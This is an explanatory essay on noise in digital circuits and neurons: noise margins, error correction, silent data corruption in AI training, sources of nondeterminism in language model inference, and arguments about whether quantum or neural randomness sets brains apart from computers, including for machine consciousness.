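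The noise margin is the largest voltage disturbance that a digital circuit tolerates before it misreads a bit. If the noise follows a bell curve, the chance of exceeding the margin depends only on the ratio of the margin to the noise's standard deviation, $\sigma$. The table assumes a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads and a gate that reads its input three billion times a second, with independent noise each time.

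| Noise margin | Margin divided by $\sigma$ | Chance of a misread each time | Average time between misreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 millivolts | 6.2 | $2.5\times10^{-10}$ | 1.3 seconds |
| 67 millivolts | 10.4 | $10^{-25}$ | 100 million years |
| 300 millivolts | 47 | About $10^{-474}$ | Effectively never |

*Noise-based Information Processing* (Kish, Khatri and colleagues, 2011) gives the same error probability for an idealised gate as the middle row. One such gate would make an error about once every hundred million years, so a chip with ten billion of them would make one about every four days. At 300 millivolts, thermal noise would practically never cause an error in all the world's computers combined. The exact figure of $10^{-474}$ isn't meaningful, because a bell curve poorly describes such rare fluctuations in a transistor, but the real probability is still far too small to matter.

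Designers need a wide margin mainly for reasons other than thermal noise. When a wire changes voltage, it disturbs its neighbours, and when many transistors switch together, the supply voltage dips. Transistors also differ slightly from one another, and they age. A chip with a supply of 0.8 volts can tolerate these effects. At 0.2 volts, even a perfect circuit has a margin of only about 100 millivolts. These effects could easily use up 60 millivolts of that, and thermal noise would then become a practical problem.

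### Restoring logic, clocks and error-correcting codes

A large margin protects a single gate, but noise can build up when a calculation passes through many. If 1,000 analogue stages each copied a voltage exactly except for 6.4 millivolts of independent noise, the final voltage would be off by about 200 millivolts. Digital gates prevent this by restoring the signal. An inverter, the simplest gate, turns a high voltage into a low one and vice versa. Its output changes steeply when the input is near the middle of the range, and hardly at all when the input is near either end. An input that is 50 millivolts too low but still clearly high therefore produces an almost perfect low output, so very little of the error reaches the next gate.

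Two inverters connected in a loop can store a bit, because each one's output maintains the other's. Most processors use cells like this for their fastest memory. *Reliability and entropy production in non-equilibrium electronic memories* (Freitas, Proesmans and Esposito, 2021) models the current in such a cell as individual electrons hopping at random through the transistors. The cell usually recovers when some electrons hop the wrong way, but very occasionally enough do so to push it past the midpoint between its two states. The loop then settles into the opposite state and stores the wrong bit.

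A clock protects the circuit from timing errors. Signals take different routes through a chip, so a gate may briefly give a wrong output before its last input arrives. Storage circuits called flip-flops record a signal only when the clock ticks, by which time it should have settled. Small random delays don't matter as long as every signal arrives before the tick.

This protection can fail for a signal from outside, such as a key press, which might change exactly as the clock ticks. The flip-flop can then stay between 0 and 1 for a time, and thermal noise can determine which value it settles to. The chance that it has not settled shrinks exponentially with time, so designers pass such signals through two or more flip-flops in a row.

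Error-correcting codes detect and correct stored bits that flip anyway. A common memory code adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. Each check bit records whether a group of data bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Every data bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so if one bit flips, the failed checks show which one. The code can correct any single error and detect any two errors in the same 72 bits, but it can miss three or more.

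### What reliability costs in energy

The energy stored in a charged wire is proportional to the square of the voltage. Charging a wire with a capacitance of 0.1 femtofarads to 0.8 volts stores about 7,700 times the thermal energy $kT$ and loses about the same amount as heat. The stored energy also becomes heat when the wire discharges. Running the same wire at 0.2 volts would use one-sixteenth as much energy.

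In *Thermal noise driven computing*, Kish (2006) estimated that processors of the time used well over $25{,}000\,kT$ per bit, although about $70\,kT$ would be enough for a low error rate. Much of the difference goes to speed, long wires and guarding against disturbances other than thermal noise. Palmer and O'Shea argue that chips could save considerable energy by giving up part of the extra voltage that keeps them deterministic.

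Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series*, modelled memory cells at very low voltages and found that the average time before a thermal bit flip grows exponentially with the square of the supply voltage. Doubling the voltage therefore quadruples both the stored energy and the exponent. If the average time were $e^{20}$ in some unit at the lower voltage, it would be roughly $e^{80}$ at the higher one, about $10^{26}$ times longer.

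They also tested a chain of several cells that hold the same bit and correct each other. This made the bit more stable, but raising the voltage achieved the same stability with less heat. Ordinary chips run at 0.7 to 1 volt, roughly 20 to 30 times the 36 millivolts that an ideal inverter needs to work at all. The model had to use voltages close to that minimum because flips at normal voltages are too rare to calculate directly.

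### Errors that still get through

Engineers call a bit flip a soft error if it leaves the hardware undamaged. Radiation is the best-known cause. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes silent errors from radiation as comparatively rare on the ground, but says they could matter more if companies put data centres in space.

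Defective processors are a bigger concern on Earth. In 2021, Harish Dixit and colleagues at Meta described a processor core that sometimes calculated the whole-number part of $1.1^{53}$ as 0, when the answer is 156. The software used the result as a file size, so it treated some files as empty and they went missing. Peter Hochschild and colleagues at Google reported that year that a few cores in every several thousand machines made similar errors. Both groups described silent data corruption, in which the hardware produces a wrong result without warning.

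Error-correcting codes in memory don't prevent these errors. If a faulty multiplier produces a wrong number, the memory will store that number faithfully.

Silent data corruption has become more visible because training an AI model can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, it disrupted the training of Google's Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and Meta reported six incidents in a 54-day run. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), which tested machines that had failed a cloud company's checks, says the usual cause is a hidden hardware defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after enough wear. Such a defect may appear random because it depends on temperature and workload, but it is a fault in a particular chip, whereas thermal noise would affect every chip of the same design.

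Altenbernd and colleagues studied the effects of such errors by flipping bits during the training of small language models. Each number in these models has a sign, an exponent that sets its rough size, and a fraction that gives the detail. Flipping the sign or a bit of the fraction made no noticeable difference to the final result. Some flips in the exponent made the model worse, and others produced values that weren't valid numbers. These larger effects are unsurprising, because flipping the exponent's highest bit changes a number by a factor of $2^{128}$. The faults were far more frequent than in real data centres, so the experiment shows which errors are dangerous but not how often they occur.

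*TrainSDC* (2026) found that the size of a fault's immediate disturbance is a poor guide to its lasting damage. In the forward pass, when the model makes its predictions, the most persistent damage came from faults in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model uses. Faults in several other parts caused larger disturbances that faded sooner. Small errors in this kind of trained program can therefore disappear without any circuit correcting them.

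Altenbernd and colleagues also compared each faulty run with a fault-free run that used the same starting values and the same data in the same order. Two runs without an injected fault ended with exactly the same parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. This is direct evidence that ordinary transistor noise did not affect the result of a very long calculation.

### Why a language model gives different answers

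Chatbots often give different answers to the same question, mainly because their software is designed to choose at random, rather than because of noise in the hardware. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software then picks one using pseudo-random numbers. A deterministic program generates these numbers, so starting it from the same number, called the seed, gives the same choices again.

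Users can reduce this randomness with a setting called temperature, which has nothing to do with heat. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token. Repeated runs should then give identical answers, but in practice they often don't.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining differences to rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. For example, $(0.1+10^{20})-10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to such a large number, while $0.1+(10^{20}-10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

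A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. The same question may therefore produce slightly different probabilities when sent again, because other people are using the server. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then changes too. LMSYS, in a 2025 account of its own deterministic software, also treats varying batch sizes as the largest source of these differences. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* adds that changing the number or type of chips can have a similar effect, especially in models that write out long chains of reasoning.

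Thinking Machines Lab tested its explanation by asking a large model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the lab changed the software to add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26, which helps to explain why companies don't use it by default.

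If thermal noise had caused the differences, changing the order of the additions wouldn't have removed them. The researchers also point out that a graphics chip gives the same result, down to the last bit, each time it multiplies the same two matrices. Their example repeats one multiplication 1,000 times, which takes about 17 trillion additions and multiplications.

Physical noise can still influence a chatbot's answer through the random seed, which a server may take from a circuit that measures thermal noise. But this noise affects the answer only because an engineer designed the system to use it, and a fixed seed would remove its effect.

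## Whether neural noise and transistor noise differ in kind

Noise can determine whether a neuron fires, but it almost never changes what a processor calculates. This difference in role doesn't show that the two kinds of noise have different sources or statistics, or that noise lets a brain compute anything a chip can't.

### One ion channel and one electron trap

The closest match is between a single ion channel and a single defect in a transistor. Both make a current jump at random between two levels, the channel by opening and closing and the defect by capturing and releasing an electron.

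The simplest model of a channel has two rates. A closed channel opens at an average rate $\alpha$ and an open one closes at an average rate $\beta$, however long it has been in that state. The channel is then open for a fraction $p=\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ of the time, and the spectral density of its current at frequency $f$ is

$$S_I(f)=\frac{4(\Delta I)^2\,p(1-p)\,\tau}{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}\qquad\text{with}\qquad\tau=\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}$$

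where $\Delta I$ is the height of the jump. The same formula describes the transistor if $\alpha$ is the rate at which the defect releases its electron and $\beta$ the rate at which it captures one. On this model, someone who had only a recording, without the scales for current and time, couldn't tell which device it came from.

Real ion channels and transistors are more complicated, but in similar ways. Many channels open in rapid bursts separated by long pauses, and the silicon defect in the 2024 experiment also alternated between fast switching and long inactivity. Both systems also amplify tiny events. An open sodium channel lets through roughly 14,000 ions in a millisecond, so a small movement of one protein produces a measurable current. In a transistor, a captured electron repels others nearby, so it can reduce a current carried by a great many electrons.

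Neural noise and transistor noise have different sources. Heat changes the shape of the channel protein in a neuron, whereas an electron in a transistor usually enters or leaves a defect through a combination of heat and tunnelling. Transistor noise is therefore more obviously quantum. If a quantum source were enough to make noise special, this would apply more clearly to transistor noise than to neural noise.

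### Thermal voltage on a membrane and on a wire

Heat also makes the voltage across a membrane fluctuate, just as it does on a wire in a chip. The typical size is $\sqrt{kT/C}$ in both cases. A square micrometre of membrane has a capacitance of about 10 femtofarads, which gives these figures:

| | Membrane, 1 square micrometre | Wire in a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | 10 femtofarads | 0.1 femtofarads |
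| Thermal noise | 0.65 millivolts | 6.4 millivolts |
| Full signal | About 100 millivolts | 800 millivolts |
| Signal divided by noise | About 150 | About 125 |
| Disturbance that can cause a false signal | About 10 millivolts | About 300 millivolts |
| Disturbance divided by noise | About 15 | About 47 |
| Time over which the noise changes | About 10 milliseconds | About a picosecond |

The wire has ten times as much noise because its capacitance is 100 times smaller, but the signal-to-noise ratio is similar. The membrane's noise changes about ten billion times more slowly. These are all differences of scale. An engineer could record the noise on the wire, slow the recording down and reduce its amplitude, and the result would have the same statistics as the noise on the membrane.

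Thermal noise is a minor part of the voltage noise in a whole neuron. In a cell with a capacitance of 100 picofarads, it is only about 0.007 millivolts, whereas recordings show fluctuations of up to 0.3 millivolts, mostly from ion channels. Channels produce more noise because the cell's pumps keep the ion concentrations unequal, so every opening lets a current flow. A power supply similarly keeps a working chip out of balance by holding different parts at different voltages.

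### Whether neurons benefit from their noise

Engineers use extra energy to keep noise margins wide. Palmer and O'Shea propose that the brain's thinnest neurons instead evolved to tolerate noise in order to save energy, and then to make use of that noise.

Thin axons use less energy than thick ones, but they are slower and less reliable. A neuron has to charge its membrane to fire, and its pumps then use energy to restore the ion concentrations. A 0.1-micrometre-wide axon has a tenth as much membrane per millimetre as an axon 1 micrometre wide, so an impulse needs about a tenth as many ions.

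The proposed benefit of noise is that it helps a search escape from dead ends. Suppose that a salesman wants the shortest route through 20 cities. There are about $6\times10^{16}$ possible routes, too many to check one by one. A program could start with any route and keep making small changes that shorten it, but it may reach a route that no small change improves, even though a very different route is much shorter. A method called simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a change that makes the route longer by an amount $\Delta$, with probability

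$$P=e^{-\Delta/T}$$

Here $T$ is a setting that the program gradually lowers. If $\Delta$ is 1, the program accepts the longer route 37% of the time when $T$ is 1, but only 0.005% of the time when $T$ is 0.1. It therefore explores widely at first and settles on a route later.

Palmer and O'Shea point out that bumblebees find short routes between artificial flowers, and that most neurons in a bee's brain have branches less than 0.1 micrometres wide. This is weak evidence that noise helps the bees, because it shows only that they can solve such problems and that their neurons are probably noisy. To test whether it does, researchers would have to change the noise without changing anything else about the neurons.

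They also suggest that the brain directs energy to a few large, reliable neurons when someone concentrates, and spreads it over many thin, noisy ones when the person relaxes, which can produce unexpected ideas. Palmer uses this to explain why mathematicians often report having their best ideas while resting. His example is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, which multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list and adds one. Noise might have produced the idea of adding one, and careful reasoning would then have confirmed that it worked.

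This account doesn't explain how an impulse that arrives at the wrong time leads to an idea that is relevant to the problem. A deterministic search that continued unconsciously could also produce an idea during a rest. The distinction between noisy and reliable neurons is sound, but nobody has shown that the brain switches between them in this way.

Better evidence supports a simpler benefit called stochastic resonance. If a regular signal is slightly too weak to make a neuron fire, a little noise will sometimes push the voltage over the threshold. This happens most often at the signal's peaks, so the impulses reveal the signal's rhythm. Experimenters demonstrated this in touch-sensitive cells from crayfish in 1993, using noise they added from outside the nervous system.

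*A theoretical basis for efficient computations with noisy spiking neurons* (Jonke, Habenschuss and Maass, 2014) showed that simulated neurons can use noise to search for short routes between cities. The network has a group of neurons for each step of the route, with one neuron per city, and normally only one neuron in each group is active. The connections between neurons determine an "energy" $E$ for every pattern of activity, which is lower for shorter routes. Because the neurons fire at random, the network keeps changing its pattern, and the time it spends in each pattern is proportional to $e^{-E}$. It quickly found good routes through 38 cities.

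Their network also has an advantage over a comparable one without impulses. Because an impulse in the model keeps a neuron active for exactly 10 milliseconds, several groups of neurons sometimes fall silent at about the same time. The network can then jump to a very different route without passing through all the bad ones in between. Jonke and colleagues say that they weren't trying to model real brains, and that conventional computers already solve these problems very efficiently. Their result makes it more plausible that noise is useful in neurons, but it also shows that the noise doesn't need a biological source to be useful.

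### Chips that compute with noise

Most chips suppress noise, but engineers have designed some that use it. In Kish's 2006 proposal, a 0 is zero voltage and a 1 is a voltage $U$ no larger than the thermal noise. The next gate reads a 1 whenever the signal plus the noise is above zero, so it reads a 0 correctly half the time. If $U$ is half the size of the noise, it reads a 1 correctly about 69% of the time.

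Each reading carries very little information, but the weak signal also takes very little energy to produce. Both quantities are proportional to $U^2$, so the energy per bit of information doesn't depend on how weak the signal is:

$$E_{\text{bit}}=\frac{\pi\ln2}{2}\,kT\approx1.1\,kT$$

The calculation appears to omit the averaging over zeros and ones that Kish describes, and including it would give about $4.4\,kT$. Either figure is far below the $70\,kT$ he gives for ordinary logic with few errors. But he acknowledges that correcting the errors could increase the energy by orders of magnitude, and he leaves open whether a machine that worked like a brain would need to correct them.

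More recent designs use noise to draw random samples, so they don't need to remove it afterwards. One building block is the probabilistic bit, a circuit whose output jumps at random between 0 and 1. In the usual model, an input voltage $V$ sets the probability of a 1:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V-V_{1/2})/s}}$$

Here $V_{1/2}$ is the voltage at which the odds are even, and $s$ sets how sharply the odds change with voltage. The simplest model of a voltage-sensitive ion channel uses the same formula for the probability that the channel is open.

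In 2025, Extropic, the company behind the 2026 noise measurements in low-voltage circuits, proposed a chip in which transistors generate random samples from their own thermal noise. It estimated that such a chip could match a graphics chip on a simple image-generation task using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. The estimate was not based on measurements of a finished chip, and the task was much easier than those that commercial image generators handle.

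A technique called thermodynamic computing solves equations by measuring fluctuations. The noise on a capacitor has a variance of $kT/C$, so measuring the variance in effect calculates $1/C$. Coupled circuits can invert a whole matrix, because the way their voltages fluctuate together reveals the matrix's inverse. Denis Melanson and colleagues at the company Normal Computing reported in 2025 that they had inverted small matrices using noise in eight coupled circuits.

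Neurons and ordinary digital chips may differ in how they use noise, but this comes from how engineers design the chips. Transistors can also exploit noise.

### What random choices add to a computer's power

In 1956, Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved that fair coin flips don't let a machine compute any function that an ordinary computer can't. Suppose that a machine flips coins as it works and, for every input, has a better than even chance of stopping with the right answer. An ordinary computer can find the same answer without any coins:

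1. It simulates the machine on every possible sequence of flips, for longer and longer sequences.
2. Whenever the simulated machine stops after $k$ flips, the computer adds $2^{-k}$, the probability of those flips, to the total for that answer.
3. It stops when one answer's total exceeds 1/2, and returns that answer.

For example, if the machine answers 7 after heads and also after tails followed by heads, the total probability of 7 is 3/4 and the computer can stop. Wrong answers never reach 1/2, because their total probability is less than 1/2.

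The theorem holds even if the machine has only a tiny chance of getting the whole function right. In that case, some finite series of opening flips makes success more likely than not, and a program can have that series built in.

A machine with a coin can print an endless sequence that no program can print, by printing the results of its flips. But the sequence would be different each time, and the chance of getting any particular one is zero, so this doesn't help to answer a question that has a definite answer.

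The theorem also covers biased coins, as long as a program can calculate the bias to any accuracy. The exception is a bias that no program can calculate, because a machine could still obtain its digits by flipping the coin many times. This exception is unlikely to help a neuron. Estimating an ion channel's opening probability to just 20 binary digits would take about 270 billion independent trials, or nearly nine years at a thousand per second. The probability would also have to stay constant to within about one part in a million, but in a neuron it changes whenever the voltage does.

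This is a problem for one of Palmer and O'Shea's claims. They accept that people can see mathematical truths that no algorithm can prove, and explain this by saying that noise in neurons ultimately comes from quantum decoherence, which isn't algorithmic. Palmer later repeated the explanation. But in their account, noise only suggests ideas, which careful reasoning then checks. If the reasoning follows an algorithm, a program can work through every possible suggestion in turn and check each one the same way. It might take much longer, but it would eventually find every proof the noisy brain could find.

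Randomness can save time, however. In the 1970s, mathematicians found tests for whether a large number is prime that used random choices and were much faster than any non-random test then proven to work. It took until 2002 for researchers to find a non-random test whose running time also grows as a power of the number's length. Many computer scientists suspect that randomness never gives a much larger advantage than this, but nobody has proved it. If randomness does give a larger advantage, a chip with a source of noise can have it too.

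### Replacing the chance events in a neuron

A thought experiment replaces the source of chance in a neuron in two stages. First, a quantum device controls each ion channel. Many times a millisecond, the device sends a photon at a partly silvered mirror, and the channel opens or closes depending on whether the photon passes through. The device adjusts the odds according to the membrane voltage, so the channel is exactly as likely to open at any moment as it was before. Then a pseudo-random number generator replaces the photons and mirrors.

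The first replacement changes the source of the noise but not its statistics, so the neuron has the same probability of firing after any given input. It may fire on an occasion when it otherwise wouldn't have, but an ordinary neuron's response also varies when the same stimulus is repeated.

The second replacement depends on the quality of the program, because poor pseudo-random numbers can cause errors. In 1992, Alan Ferrenberg and colleagues found that a widely trusted generator gave wrong results in simulations of magnets because its numbers contained hidden patterns. Palmer and O'Shea similarly warn that searches based on simple deterministic chaos can get stuck.

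But cryptographers design much better generators, whose output no efficient program should be able to distinguish from coin flips without knowing the seed. If a neuron behaved noticeably differently with such a generator than with true randomness, and a computer could simulate the neuron efficiently, then anyone could use the simulation to tell the two apart and attack the encryption. Nobody has proved that perfectly secure generators exist, but it would be very surprising if simulating an ordinary neuron could break generators that cryptographers can't. This supports Tegmark's remark that a random number generator can take the place of the brain's quantum randomness.

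The generators are classical and separate, so they would fail as substitutes if the neuron used entanglement between its channels, but there is no evidence that it does.

Energy use would also change. Suppose a neuron has a million channels and each needs a thousand random numbers per second. If generating each number takes a trillionth of a joule, the neuron would use a milliwatt, and 86 billion such neurons would use 86 megawatts. A real brain runs on 20 watts and needs no extra energy to generate its noise. Palmer is right that physical noise has a practical advantage, although chips can use it too.

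Anyone who knew the seeds and the inputs could also rerun the neuron and get exactly the same impulses, which nobody could do before the replacement.

### Aaronson's argument about copying

The best argument that brains and computers differ in kind starts from this difference. In principle, anyone can copy a program, run it again from the same state and see what it will do. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) asks whether the laws of physics prevent anyone from doing this to a brain. He doesn't think the brain is a quantum computer, and he calls himself sceptical of the picture he explores.

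Aaronson first explains why it matters whether people could copy minds. If they could, a climber could make a backup before a dangerous trip. A traveller could go to Mars by sending a description of their brain by radio, but would then have to decide what to do with the original left on Earth. Aaronson doesn't take these puzzles as evidence that copying is impossible.

The physical basis for his argument is the no-cloning theorem, which says that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Suppose that a device correctly copies the states "up" and "down". Quantum states change linearly, so when the device receives a superposition of the two, it produces

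$$a\,|\uparrow\uparrow\rangle+b\,|\downarrow\downarrow\rangle$$

Two real copies of the superposition would be in a different state:

$$a^2\,|\uparrow\uparrow\rangle+ab\,|\uparrow\downarrow\rangle+ab\,|\downarrow\uparrow\rangle+b^2\,|\downarrow\downarrow\rangle$$

These are the same only if $a$ or $b$ is zero. Quantum teleportation can transfer an unknown state to a distant place, but it always destroys the original. If minds depended on such states, the traveller to Mars wouldn't leave an original behind.

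Aaronson is interested in *Knightian* uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which even the odds are unknowable. He doesn't count ordinary quantum chance as an important kind of unpredictability, because physicists know the odds. They can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but they can state the probability very accurately. He anticipates the objection that engineers could fit a chip with a quantum random source, so that nobody could rerun its program exactly either, but physicists could state the probabilities of that chip's output just as accurately.

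To get this kind of uncertainty from physics, he proposes "freebits". A freebit is a qubit whose state goes back to the beginning of the universe and never depended on anything that someone could have measured without disturbing it. The laws of physics don't specify how the universe began, so nobody could calculate the odds for such a qubit. Measuring it wouldn't reveal its state either, because the measurement would disturb it. If a freebit reached a brain and the brain's activity amplified it, nobody could predict the resulting decision or even its probability.

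Aaronson's main candidate for carrying freebits is the cosmic microwave background, radiation that has travelled through space since about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. He mentions two problems with it. The hot early universe may already have made the photons' states depend on something measurable, and people in a deep mine, shielded from the radiation, would apparently lose their freedom until they came out. He concludes that these photons could be only part of the explanation.

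A typical background photon also has only about a fortieth of the thermal energy $kT$ at body temperature. Skin absorbs such photons within about a millimetre, and a warm body gives off hundreds of times as much radiation at the same frequency, so it is hard to see how one of these photons could noticeably change the odds that a particular ion channel opens.

Aaronson uses similar reasoning to exclude the weather. A butterfly can change whether a storm happens, but it hardly changes the *probability* of a storm, because so many other random disturbances affect the result. He thinks brains might be different, because a neuron near its threshold may or may not fire, and one decision can change a person's life. But such a neuron is also exposed to random noise from a huge number of channels and synapses. A freebit would matter only if it noticeably shifted the odds despite this noise, and nobody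 has found a case where one does.

In the objection that Aaronson takes most seriously, an AI program can converse as well as a person and gets its random numbers from sensors tracking a gerbil in a box. If freebits affect the gerbil's brain, they also make the AI unpredictable. It would be strange if the AI were free only while connected to the gerbil. But then it is unclear why a similar source of uncertainty should matter when it is inside the skull.

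He answers that the AI's intelligence and its source of uncertainty are separate parts, so someone could swap the gerbil for an ordinary random number generator. In a brain, the two might be impossible to separate. This may be true, but it doesn't distinguish neurons from transistors, because in chips like Extropic's the noise arises in the same circuits that do the computing, so nobody could simply remove it. The no-cloning theorem also applies to the atoms in every chip. People can copy a program because digital designers made its behaviour depend only on voltages that are easy to measure. A machine designed differently might be as hard to copy as a brain.

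People can therefore pause, copy and rerun a digital computer exactly, but probably not a brain. This could matter a great deal for personal identity, depending on how exact a copy has to be to count as the same person. Thermal motion scrambles the microscopic state of a brain trillions of times a second, yet its owner remains the same person. If the important information is in the connections between neurons, a copy that ignored the microscopic state might be good enough, although it would soon behave differently from the original.

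Aaronson regards this as an empirical question. His picture requires microscopic events to change a brain's activity within a reasonable time and to leave no other measurable traces. Neuroscientists could eventually find out whether these requirements are met.

### Penrose's collapse and the appearance of chance

Roger Penrose would object to replacing quantum events in the brain with pseudo-random numbers. He believes that the outcome of a quantum collapse only looks random and actually follows a non-computable rule, and that this rule makes understanding possible. If he is right, replacing the outcome with a coin flip or the output of a program would remove the brain's ability to understand.

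Statistical tests on individual outcomes can't refute this, because a sequence can look exactly like coin flips and still contain information that no program could produce. One example is the binary digits of Ω, which the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined as the probability that a randomly chosen program will eventually stop. These digits pass every test of randomness that a computer can carry out, but anyone who knew the first 1,000 could, in principle, determine whether any given program of up to 1,000 bits ever stops.

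But the brain would have to be able to use the information. Suppose a mathematician wants to know whether a statement is true, and quantum theory gives even odds for the two outcomes of some collapse in the mathematician's brain. If the collapse reliably indicated the right answer, repeating the process with the same statement would give the same outcome every time, which experimenters could detect as a violation of quantum theory's probabilities. If collapses instead always produced the digits of Ω in order, whatever the question, the outcomes in separate brains would match, which experimenters could also detect. Non-random collapse could escape both tests if its pattern depended on the brain's whole history, but Penrose would then have to explain how the brain extracts an answer from it.

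No such violation is known. If one were found, brains would differ in computing power from any existing chip, though perhaps not from every future machine. In Orch OR, objective reduction happens throughout the universe, so engineers might be able to build a device that uses it.

### What this means for machine consciousness

A system could match a brain's behaviour without being conscious, so the arguments about computing power don't settle whether a digital machine could have experiences. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) classifies 14 objections to digital consciousness by level (whether they concern a system's outputs, its algorithm or its physical structure) and by force. The weakest objections are that computation alone doesn't produce consciousness, which doesn't rule out a conscious digital machine. Stronger ones are that building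 such a machine would be very difficult, and the strongest are that it is impossible.

The argument from Gödel's theorem concerns outputs and has the strongest force because, if it is correct, minds can do something that no digital computer can. Campero and colleagues treat quantum properties as an objection about physical structure and give it the weakest force. They add that it would probably have the strongest force if consciousness required quantum computation and quantum computation didn't count as digital.

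Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions between brain, body and surroundings. Digital computers, they say, suppress chaos and can only approximate the equations that describe it. But noise weakens this argument. Thermal noise of 0.65 millivolts on a neural signal of 100 millivolts leaves only about 150 distinguishable levels at any moment, or roughly seven bits, while computers routinely use numbers with 52 or more bits. A simulation can't follow one exact chaotic path for long, but a noisy brain wouldn't follow the same path twice either, so the simulation only needs to get the probabilities of different paths right.

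What a machine would need depends on which physical property consciousness requires, if it requires one at all:

| Consciousness requires | Ordinary digital chip | Other machines |
|---|---|---|
| Random events with the right statistics | Pseudo-random numbers are enough | Physical noise also works |
| Random events with a physical source | Possible with a noise circuit | Possible |
| Coherence in the parts | Can only simulate it | Possible if the parts are coherent |
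| Quantum computation | Can simulate it, but usually far too slowly | Possible on a quantum computer |
| Non-computable collapse | Impossible | Possible only if engineers can use the same physics |

If neurons need quantum coherence only to produce the right chemical reactions, a digital machine can do without it by using the measured reaction rates. If coherence is necessary for experience itself, a simulation on ordinary chips might behave exactly like a person and feel nothing. Those who think that consciousness depends only on computation would disagree, because they think a sufficiently detailed simulation would be conscious.

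A theory of consciousness that requires quantum coherence also has to specify which kind. Electrons in every transistor behave as coherent waves over many atoms, yet few people would call a transistor conscious. Google's quantum chip keeps dozens of qubits in entangled states, so a theory that required only entanglement might imply that the chip is conscious. Orch OR avoids this implication by requiring a collapse caused by gravity, which depends on how much the superposed states differ in where their mass is. The states of a superconducting qubit differ very little in this way. A machine would have to put far more matter into superposition than any existing quantum computer does to meet the requirement.

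Gradual replacement is a common argument for machine consciousness. If engineers replaced a person's neurons one at a time with chips that did the same job, it seems unlikely that the person's experience would disappear without their noticing. Campero and colleagues describe an objection by the philosopher Rosa Cao, who argues that no chip could do the same job because a neuron responds to so many chemicals and changes itself so constantly. This is a serious objection to replacing whole neurons, but it has much less force against replacing only their source of randomness. The chemistry and connections would remain, and only the cause of each random ion channel opening would be different. Someone who thinks this would end consciousness has to explain why experience depends on where a random event came from, when nothing else in the brain depends on it.
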